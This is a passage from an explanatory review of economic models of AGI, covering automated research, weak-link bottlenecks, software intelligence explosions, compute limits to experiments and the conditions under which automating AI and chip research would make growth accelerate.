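In their basic research model, long-run technological growth equals population growth multiplied by a ratio r. The ratio is higher when extra researchers add a lot of new ideas, and lower when ideas quickly become harder to find. The results of Bloom and colleagues imply that r is about one-third, so population growth of 1% a year would support technological growth of about 0.33%. If machines do the research and people still make the goods, r / (1 − r) replaces r, and technological growth rises to 0.5%, which is about 50% faster but far from explosive. Growth stays limited because the machines need resources, and human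 labour still limits the output that pays for them.

A higher r changes the result a good deal. One estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite is three-fifths, if researchers' average ability doesn't fall as their numbers grow, as it wouldn't with copies of one very able system. Automating research would then raise technological growth from 0.6% to 1.5% a year. If r is above one, growth keeps accelerating. Estimates are around five for computer chips and also above one for AI software, although they leave out ideas and inputs from other fields. Davidson and co-authors have worked out a combined condition for hardware and software. An economist who expects little change in research generally could therefore still expect AI research inside a lab to accelerate.

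The long-run rates also don't include a temporary effect that could be large. The United States spends less than 2% of its output on information-processing equipment, so it could increase the number of automated researchers many times over before it ran short of people to build chips. These researchers might also invent machines to do the remaining production work. In that case, research would matter mainly because it brought full automation sooner, even if most of the extra output later came from ordinary jobs.

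Automated researchers might run short of information about the world. Much of what people know about running a hospital or repairing a lorry comes from doing it, and AI systems may have to learn it on the job too. Trammell and Korinek point out that technological progress would then depend on the size of the economy as well as the amount of computing. Drexler's fleet of learning cars is a simple example. A company would have to deploy its copies widely to give its automated researchers enough information.

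Faster research could also discourage investment in research. A firm develops a new engine because it expects to sell it for some years before a better one appears. If competitors' AI systems could produce a better one within weeks, the firm might not recover its costs. In some growth models, this effect is strong enough to stop automated research from speeding up growth at all, even though society would benefit from the inventions.

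### What people would earn and where the compute would go

Restrepo assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. For physical work, he assumes that computers can control the necessary machines. Even so, automating a task would not always make sense, since the compute might be worth more elsewhere.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods and doing science, while his examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and customer support. He shows that copies of trained systems eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Output then grows as fast as the supply of compute, even if people keep some of the supplementary work.

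People in bottleneck jobs would earn what it would cost to replace them with compute. If the compute that could do an electrician's job would otherwise produce $30,000 worth of goods a year, no firm would pay an electrician much more than that. People in supplementary jobs would earn less than it would cost to replace them, so firms wouldn't automate their work. Output would keep growing while these wages stayed roughly fixed, so labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Total wages would still be higher than before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up a separate economy without AI and earn what they used to. This argument is weaker if they would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

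How copies spread would depend on whether compute or methods of automation were in short supply. If compute were scarce, firms would start with the tasks that needed the least of it, and wages would change gradually. If compute were plentiful and only the methods were missing, copies could take over each task as soon as someone worked out how to automate it, and wages in that line of work could drop suddenly.

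Restrepo also calculates how society should divide compute between production and science. If r is one-third and compute grows by 30% a year, output grows by 30% a year when all compute goes to production and by 10% when it all goes to science. Splitting compute between the two gives 40%, because better technology raises the output of each unit used in production. If the discount rate is 2% and each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the best long-run share of compute for science is about 24%.

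That is close to research's best share of all work in the growth accounts, which was between one-sixth and one-third. But Restrepo finds that science should get more than its long-run share at first if the economy's stock of knowledge is below what its researchers and compute could support. This is a good argument for doing research early, though it applies to science in general. His model does not include AI research, which would reduce the compute needed for each job.

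In Restrepo's model, the supply of compute grows at a fixed rate, so the economy's growth rate stabilizes. In Erdil and Besiroglu's toy model, copies of the trained systems make the chips, so more output leads to more compute, and growth keeps accelerating.

### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects much slower effects. He calls bottlenecks "weak links", and his standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The quality of the other parts made no difference. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he applies the same reasoning to mental work. A computer can do an enormous calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

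Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the most that an economy could gain by automating one group of tasks perfectly and leaving everything else alone. If those tasks account for a share x of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − x))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In the first section's simple case, kneading took half the baker's time and σ was one half, so a machine that kneaded instantly doubled the output of bread.

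Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If σ is one half, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti now prefer, the gain would be less than 1%. At that value, automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of the published version of Jones's article, also reports a 19% gain from automating cognitive work, but there cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

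These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If cognitive work is half of all labour and everyone who did it became equally good at the remaining jobs, human labour in those jobs would double. Extending the formula to allow for this gives a gain of 48% at an elasticity of 0.3. If the country also doubled its buildings and machines, output would be 2.4 times its original level. Many office workers would make poor electricians, so the true figure might be well below this, but 19% is too low for any period long enough for people to change jobs.

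### Slow growth, and a faster version of the same model

Jones and Tonetti's main model does allow workers to move between tasks. They first measure past automation, using ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks American industries have needed since 1950 and estimate how far each had been automated. By this measure, machines did about a third of all tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity at automated tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at the rest. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87% less than it did.

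That number depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast tasks moved to machines. If tasks moved only half as fast, the minimum gap between the productivity growth of machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. A more secure conclusion is that machines raised output over many decades both because they improved quickly and because people kept finding new tasks for them.

Jones and Tonetti's projections assume that part of output pays for research and that new ideas improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth therefore accelerates, but only slowly if automation continues at its past pace. The March 2026 version of their paper puts income per person in 2060 only 13% above its existing trend. The more widely quoted figures, 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, come from their January draft,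 which used an elasticity of 0.5. Jones's May 2026 slides give 15% in place of the March version's 13%.

In a second scenario, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income, so the model must leave out something that would eventually matter, such as land. The scenario starts with growth already at 4.2% a year, so it works better as a thought experiment than as a forecast from today.

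The difference between the two scenarios comes from how quickly machines improve and take over new tasks. Both use the same elasticity of substitution, so weak links alone can't explain it. In the slow scenario, output follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task, all but a vanishing few, or only 97% of them, while in the fast scenario the three paths separate within decades.

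### Why the forecasts are so far apart

The best evidence for the slow view is how little growth has changed. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, the internal combustion engine and the internet. Computing power has increased about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s without a comparable effect on productivity. The January draft also reports that the share of American business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0%, as computers became cheaper faster than firms found new uses for them. An elasticity below one would produce this result.

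But all of this evidence comes from a world in which people still did a large share of the work. It can show what happens when a technology automates more tasks and leaves others, but not what happens when the last important tasks are automated. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 95% of tasks perfectly would raise output about 3.6-fold if nothing else changed. Automating the last 5% would remove the limit altogether. Jones and Tonetti's own theory therefore implies that the largest gains come at the end, as people who expect explosive growth also believe.

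Critics mostly object to estimating the future speed of automation from its past speed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task. Coey (2026) replies in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that innovators have strong reasons to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. If electricians were the last people a builder had to hire, a robot that could wire a house would be extremely valuable, and companies would compete to develop it. Coey also points out that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular.

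Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers firms could increase by investing. This would change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already allow capital to replace people completely at any task where it is good enough, and a copy of an AI is a kind of capital. The disagreement is about how soon copies will be good enough at the remaining tasks.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), an earlier review by Erdil and Besiroglu, considers nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

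In GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, the speed of automation depends on computing instead of its historical pace. Investment in chips and software raises effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do, and the extra output funds more investment. Tasks that AI can't yet do hold back output in this model as well. But automation can go much faster than it did in the twentieth century if investment in computing grows quickly enough, so economic growth can rise sharply before AI can do every task. How much compute each task needs is an assumption, and probably the hardest one to check.

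The effect on output also depends heavily on robots, because copied software can't do physical work without them. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through the night, for at least several decades. Jones's slides mention self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

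Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts robots that do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post compares this with 13% for the same year in Jones's fastest scenario, a figure also in Jones's May slides, and attributes nearly all of the difference to when such robots arrive. It argues that robot software now mainly needs more data and computing, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. That may be right, but the evidence is mostly rapid progress on cognitive tests and a few demonstrations of dexterity, which only weakly support a date as early as 2030.

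The capital-only calculation doesn't apply until such robots exist, because machines can't yet do all the work of making more machines. Copies could still fill most office jobs, which would raise output by an estimated 20% to 140% under the weak-links formula, depending on how well people and investment moved into the remaining work. If physical work limits output, some of the most valuable copies would be those designing robots and the factories to build them. Only a small part of the workforce does this engineering now, and much of it happens outside AI labs.

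## Whether a lab could speed up AI by automating its own research

Most of the growth models above leave out the lab-first possibility that copies of a model develop its successor. This could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which better training methods, data and code are enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more chips or human staff. A small amount of work inside one company could then determine how quickly AI improves for every other use.

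Treating hardware as fixed is a useful short-term assumption because a lab can use better software almost at once, whereas new chip factories and datacentres take years to build. Feedback through chips or a growing economy would be slower.

### How the loop works and why it can fade

Suppose a lab's AI can do everything its researchers do, and the lab finds a way to run it with half the computation. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. (The lab could also use such savings to train a more able model.) The next halving takes more work because the lab has already used the easiest ideas. If it takes one and a half times as much work, twice as many researchers will finish it in three-quarters of the time, and later halvings could come faster still. If it takes three times as much work, they will need one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though AI does all the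 research.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation behind several recent models of this loop:

speed of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of the software, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is below one when researchers repeat each other's work, and β is higher when ideas run out faster. If better software lets a lab run proportionally more AI researchers, progress accelerates as long as λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r from the last section, λ / β, is above one.

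Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with 90% intervals running from about 0.4 to 3.2. Using the averages, they calculate how fast software would improve after full automation if nothing else held progress back. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, about the recent pace, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as it does now.

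The timetable is probably too fast even if r is right. The average λ in this calculation is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. That is hard to believe, because researchers, whether people or machines, get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that they come from years when labs' computing grew very quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower if computing stopped growing. The estimates also measure the fall in computing needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a lab can have depends on the computing needed to run one. Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made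 after a model's main training, and one brilliant researcher may find things that any number of mediocre ones would miss.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Labs have not automated all of their research, so it also matters how much a slightly better model speeds up the work on the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that multiplies three numbers:

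return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research, again written r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled every year, so r is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A model's score rises steadily with the computation used to train it, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as extra computation does. That gives 6.5 for the last of the three numbers, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The remaining number would then have to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching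 to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The measured gain is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, and

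1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59

At that strength, each gain in efficiency would be smaller than the last. A lab that doubled its algorithmic efficiency would get enough extra research to raise efficiency by another 50%, then by 27%, then by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff were judging their own productivity, and their work is only one input to research. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain over those 16 points was twofold, the product falls to 0.28.

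But the return to research could be well above 1. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. That would raise the return to 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, which is enough for acceleration. Even then, the loop would be too weak if AI had made research less than about three times as productive. So the evidence suggests the loop is still below the threshold, but not far below it.

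The loop is also getting stronger. The 9% is an average, and early models were hardly any use in research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points made research only 20% more productive in total, the last eight must have added about 16% each to reach a fourfold gain, which is close to the threshold. Companies' own reports of faster research also suggest that the loop is strengthening, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

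Even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, a lab that keeps adding staff and chips has good reason to automate its research. If the loop's strength stayed at 0.59, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 1 / (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times, as fast as it would without the loop. At 0.28, it would grow about 1.4 times as fast.

Crossing that threshold might also bring only a short burst of faster progress. Training a model involves many separate procedures, and AI will be better at improving some than others. Once one procedure takes almost no effort, the others become the bottleneck. Some procedures also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its efficiency.

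### Why AI must do more tasks and also get cheaper

In the equation Ord describes, researchers are interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing.

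If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks left to people limit how much research output can grow. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. With that value, if AI does half of the tasks at no cost and the human researchers all move to the other half, research output can rise at most sixfold. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times today's output.

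If capability improves and efficiency doesn't, the lab has to spread the same computing over more and more tasks. It gains some flexibility but no extra workers. A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both of these returns to be above one:

efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability return = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

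where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year and research effort by 0.86. These are continuous growth rates, equivalent to growing about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing. Tadepalli also uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon moves about 60% of the remaining work from people to AI. These figures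 give a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The high capability return doesn't depend much on the elasticity. The return would still be about 1.35 if tasks could not replace one another at all. The assumption that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and none that are longer, is more doubtful. A good researcher might need only an afternoon to choose a promising direction, but a model that can already finish a week of programming might still be unable to do it.

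Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns were above one in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

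Even the efficiency estimate may be too high. Tadepalli divides progress by the growth in research staff alone, although the labs' computing was also growing quickly. If total research effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency return would be about 0.84 instead of 1.07.

The two papers' results conflict less than they appear to, because Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research, whereas Tadepalli calculates where it would lead if recent trends continued. The loop's strength can be 0.59 today and still rise to near one as AI takes over more tasks. Neither result shows what happens when other inputs run short. In Tadepalli's model, computing is used only to run AI researchers, so the model leaves out limits on the computing a lab needs for experiments and training.

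### When experiments run short

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett's case against a software intelligence explosion rests largely on the need for compute to run experiments. Erdil and Barnett would consider an explosion about as likely as not if researchers were the only input. But if AI research also needs experiments, a lab with a fixed number of chips would soon have far more researchers than it could run experiments for.

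They take an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing for experiments, both equal to one at the start. With equal weights, research output is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

At σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. As L becomes very large, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and research output approaches 2^2.33 ≈ 5, so unlimited researchers could speed up research only about fivefold. The table shows how much this limit depends on the elasticity.

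| Research labour, with experiments fixed | Output at elasticity 0.7 | Output at elasticity 0.83 | Output at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 times | 10.4 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5.0 times | 32 times | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. Weighting labour at one-third and computing at two-thirds lowers the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 from five to 2.6.

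Doing research five times as fast would still give a lab an enormous advantage, but the advantage wouldn't last. New ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output stayed near its ceiling, so progress would slow again. Erdil and Barnett expect such an acceleration to end before software becomes ten times as efficient. They also point out that, among areas of software, AI has both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, with each increasing about three to four times a year. This suggests experiments matter, though it can't show whether clever researchers could manage with fewer of them.

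In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers in AI labs directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and compared each lab's computing per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. As computing became much cheaper, labs used far more of it per employee. In the simplest model, that gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

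The result reverses if progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In this version, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

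The data can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That ratio came from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments, which is the measurement most needed to test the second version.

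Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who works on AI and economic growth, replies to Erdil and Barnett in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many thousands. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster at thinking. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as the best one.

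Davidson also argues that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs half as much computing, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. Critics could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, but algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years while the world's capacity to run such experiments fell. It fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing.

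That is a good reason to doubt that progress depends strictly on the number of very large experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed hardware, because labs kept adding both researchers and chips throughout those years. Davidson's other main argument is that a ceiling of five is too low. A large supply of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models, and most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. The table shows that values within that range give similar results until a lab has multiplied its research labour a hundredfold or more.

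Training compute could run short too. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the model. If such changes are the main source of progress, a lab whose largest training run stopped growing would eventually get little from new algorithms. However, Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that labs found methods that suit large models because they were planning to build large models. Nobody knows what researchers would find if they looked for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute.

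Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, after allowing for limits on computing. An explosion here means that effective training compute, which combines hardware and better algorithms, rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At recent rates of growth, that rise would take a little over four years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, starts from full automation and gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. Even optimists about automated AI research don't treat an explosion as certain, and all of these numbers are judgements based on the same thin data.

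### Limits to working in parallel

Extra AI researchers may only repeat one another's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard equation allows for some duplication but still wrongly assumes that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to try a change, see the result and then decide what to change next.

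Trammell adds the tools and methods that let researchers divide up their work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes AI progress faster but doesn't keep accelerating it, so an r above one is no longer enough to predict an explosion.

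Unlike people, copies of an AI can start a project knowing everything the other copies know, and can exchange code and experimental results without months of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement when machines take over from people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them may help less than adding a few researchers who think differently.

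Ord objects that each round of AI improving AI takes time. A frontier training run can last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks, and if the doublings kept shortening at the same rate, quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Ord shows that this can't happen if each round takes some minimum amount of time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each round could bring a larger improvement than the last.

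A lab could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Ord also discusses Daniel Eth and Davidson's suggestion that AI could keep finding ways to train its successors faster. That might work for several generations, but Ord expects training time to reach a lower limit eventually. So the length of each round mostly limits how extreme an explosion could become, whereas the obstacle Trammell describes could prevent one from starting.

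Trammell proposes testing the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as finding a cheaper way to train a small language model, and the same amount of time to solve it. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start repeating each other's work, and how much difference better coordination tools make. AI companies are well placed to run this experiment, and its results would be more informative than another estimate from the history of human research.

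### Narrow and broad abilities

An intelligence explosion inside a lab might not produce an AI that is good at ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output across the economy. A feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow ones. An AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper, and so speed up its own improvement at that task, while improving much more slowly at running a warehouse or advising a patient.

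Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI learns fastest where it can check its answers quickly, as it can when programming, doing mathematics or improving algorithms. An agent that changes a training program can find out within hours whether the change worked, while one that gives business advice might wait a year and never learn what would have happened without the advice. In biology, too, Chan and colleagues expect progress to rely more on slow and expensive feedback from the real world.

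For a while, a lab could have fast-improving research models and still earn most of its money from products that improved more slowly. Rapid gains in programming and mathematics would have some value to customers, but most jobs also involve work that is harder to check. Faster progress might give the lab a lead over its rivals well before it had much effect on national output.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI searching for better algorithms might discover a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, or to keep learning while it works. Either discovery could quickly make the AI useful in many more jobs. Without one, the lab would still depend on deployed copies of the AI for data about ordinary work.

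## Models that link AI research, chips and the wider economy

A lab that automates its research can add to its chips by renting out copies of its model and spending the income on more. The new chips run more automated researchers, who improve the model. Customers pay more for the better model, so the lab can buy more chips again. Someone who expects most of AGI's value to come from ordinary work can therefore also believe that research inside labs will speed everything up.

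Cunningham and colleagues add this link to a fuller version of their model, in which higher output pays for compute and data that a lab would otherwise run short of. They sum the strengths of the separate loops, so several loops that would each fade out alone can together keep progress accelerating.

Something similar happened over much of human history. More food supported more people, who had more ideas about how to grow food. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only about 60 years to double from 1.6 billion, according to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have smaller families. AI could restore it, because an economy that produces more can pay to run more copies of an AI.

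### The condition for accelerating growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how much AI would have to automate before these loops sustained themselves. They consider four kinds of work: producing goods and services, research on AI software, research on computer hardware, and general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Growth becomes explosive in the formal sense, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, when

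p + s / β_s + h / β_h + g / (ℓ × β_g) > 1

The letters p, s, h and g stand for the shares of production, software research, hardware research and general research that AI has taken over from people. Labour's share of income, ℓ, is about 0.6. Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For software it is 1, so each doubling in how good software is takes twice as much research as the last. For hardware it is 0.2, so each doubling takes only 15% more research than the last. For general research it is 3.1, so each doubling takes more than eight times as much.

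The hardware figure may look odd, since chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip research did get harder, but each doubling of its workforce still brought a great deal of progress. Phillips and Korinek (2026) describe this history in *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast with one of the paper's authors. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, while the scientific workforce behind chips has had to grow by about 8% a year. At that rate, the workforce doubles every nine years, and in that time the number of transistors on a chip doubles four or five times.

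The term for general research includes ℓ because higher productivity also makes more investment in machines worthwhile, as in Jones and Summers's correction to the growth accounts. The table shows how much each kind of work adds to the left side of the condition.

| Kind of work | β | Contribution if AI does all of it | Contribution if AI does a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | – | 1 | 0.1 |
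| Software research | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The full contributions add up to 7.54, so if AI automated the same share of everything, it would reach the threshold at 1 / 7.54, or about 13%. If it automated only software and hardware research, it would have to do 17% of each. If it automated only hardware research, 20% would be enough.

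To see why, suppose AI does a fifth of hardware research and chips become twice as good. The same number of chips now provides twice as much AI labour for that fifth, which raises total research effort by a factor of 2^0.2, or 15%. The next doubling needs that same 15% increase in effort, so progress continues at a steady pace. If AI did slightly more than a fifth, each doubling would come sooner than the last.

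Automating software research brings the sum to the threshold of one only if AI does all of it. Even then, each doubling in the number of researchers is offset by a doubling in the difficulty of the problem, so progress stays steady instead of accelerating. But if AI also does 5% of everything else, the sum rises to 1.33, and about three-quarters of the increase above one comes from hardware. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which they fitted to trends in AI progress, this combination leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a date at which the model's output becomes infinite, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, though output in a real economy could never become infinite.

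Growth would rise before AI reached the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the same work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. At that share the contributions add up to 0.6, so each round of extra growth causes another about 60% as large. At 12%, each round would be 90% as large as the last, and the total effect would be several times greater.

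### What the condition means for the two views

Automating all production of goods and services adds 1 to the sum, the same as automating all software research. Most of the world's workers are in production, while only a tiny fraction do research on AI software. Automating a research job therefore does far more to make growth accelerate than automating a production job, and automating a hardware research job does the most. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview from a Chinese business site, puts the yearly labour cost of chip design at more than $80 billion. A fifth of that is about $16 billion, compared with the roughly $1 trillion a year that American firms spend on research of all kinds. Hardware research also covers materials and manufacturing equipment, so its full cost is higher, but still a very small share of the world's wages.

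This is good support for the lab-first view as a claim about the speed of change. It is weak evidence about which use of AI adds most output, because the condition only determines whether growth keeps accelerating. If AI does a fifth of the work in goods production and firms double the amount of AI labour in that fifth, output rises by about 9% almost immediately. If AI does a fifth of the work in hardware research and firms double the AI labour there, chips take about 21 months to double instead of two years, and output that year hardly changes. Yet automating a fifth of hardware research is enough on its own to reach the threshold, while automating a fifth of goods production contributes only 0.2 to the condition.

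Estimates of the direct gains from AI do not capture this difference. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to yearly growth by multiplying together the share of jobs AI affects, the fraction of their tasks it can do, and the gain on each task. Korinek thinks this was a reasonable description of AI in 2024, but objects that it leaves out later progress and AI that helps develop better AI. Such a calculation would give AI research a low value even if that research were about to change the growth rate of everything else.

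Even if AI did all general research, it would contribute only 0.54, less than many people would expect, so AI scientists working on drugs, materials and energy could not sustain accelerating growth alone. This agrees with Trammell and Korinek, who found that automating research in general might not transform growth by itself. It also supports Erdil and Barnett's argument, which was aimed mainly at company leaders who expect most of AI's benefits to come through science.

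The links to the wider economy matter most to people who doubt the software loop. If β for software were 2.5, at the pessimistic end of the published estimates, fully automating software research would contribute only 0.4, and the loop would fade out inside a lab with fixed hardware. But with software research fully automated, AI would need to do only about 9% of the other three kinds of work to reach the threshold. On these numbers, a lab with a weak software loop would have good reason to get copies of its AI into chip companies and ordinary firms early.

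### Chip research, between the lab and the economy

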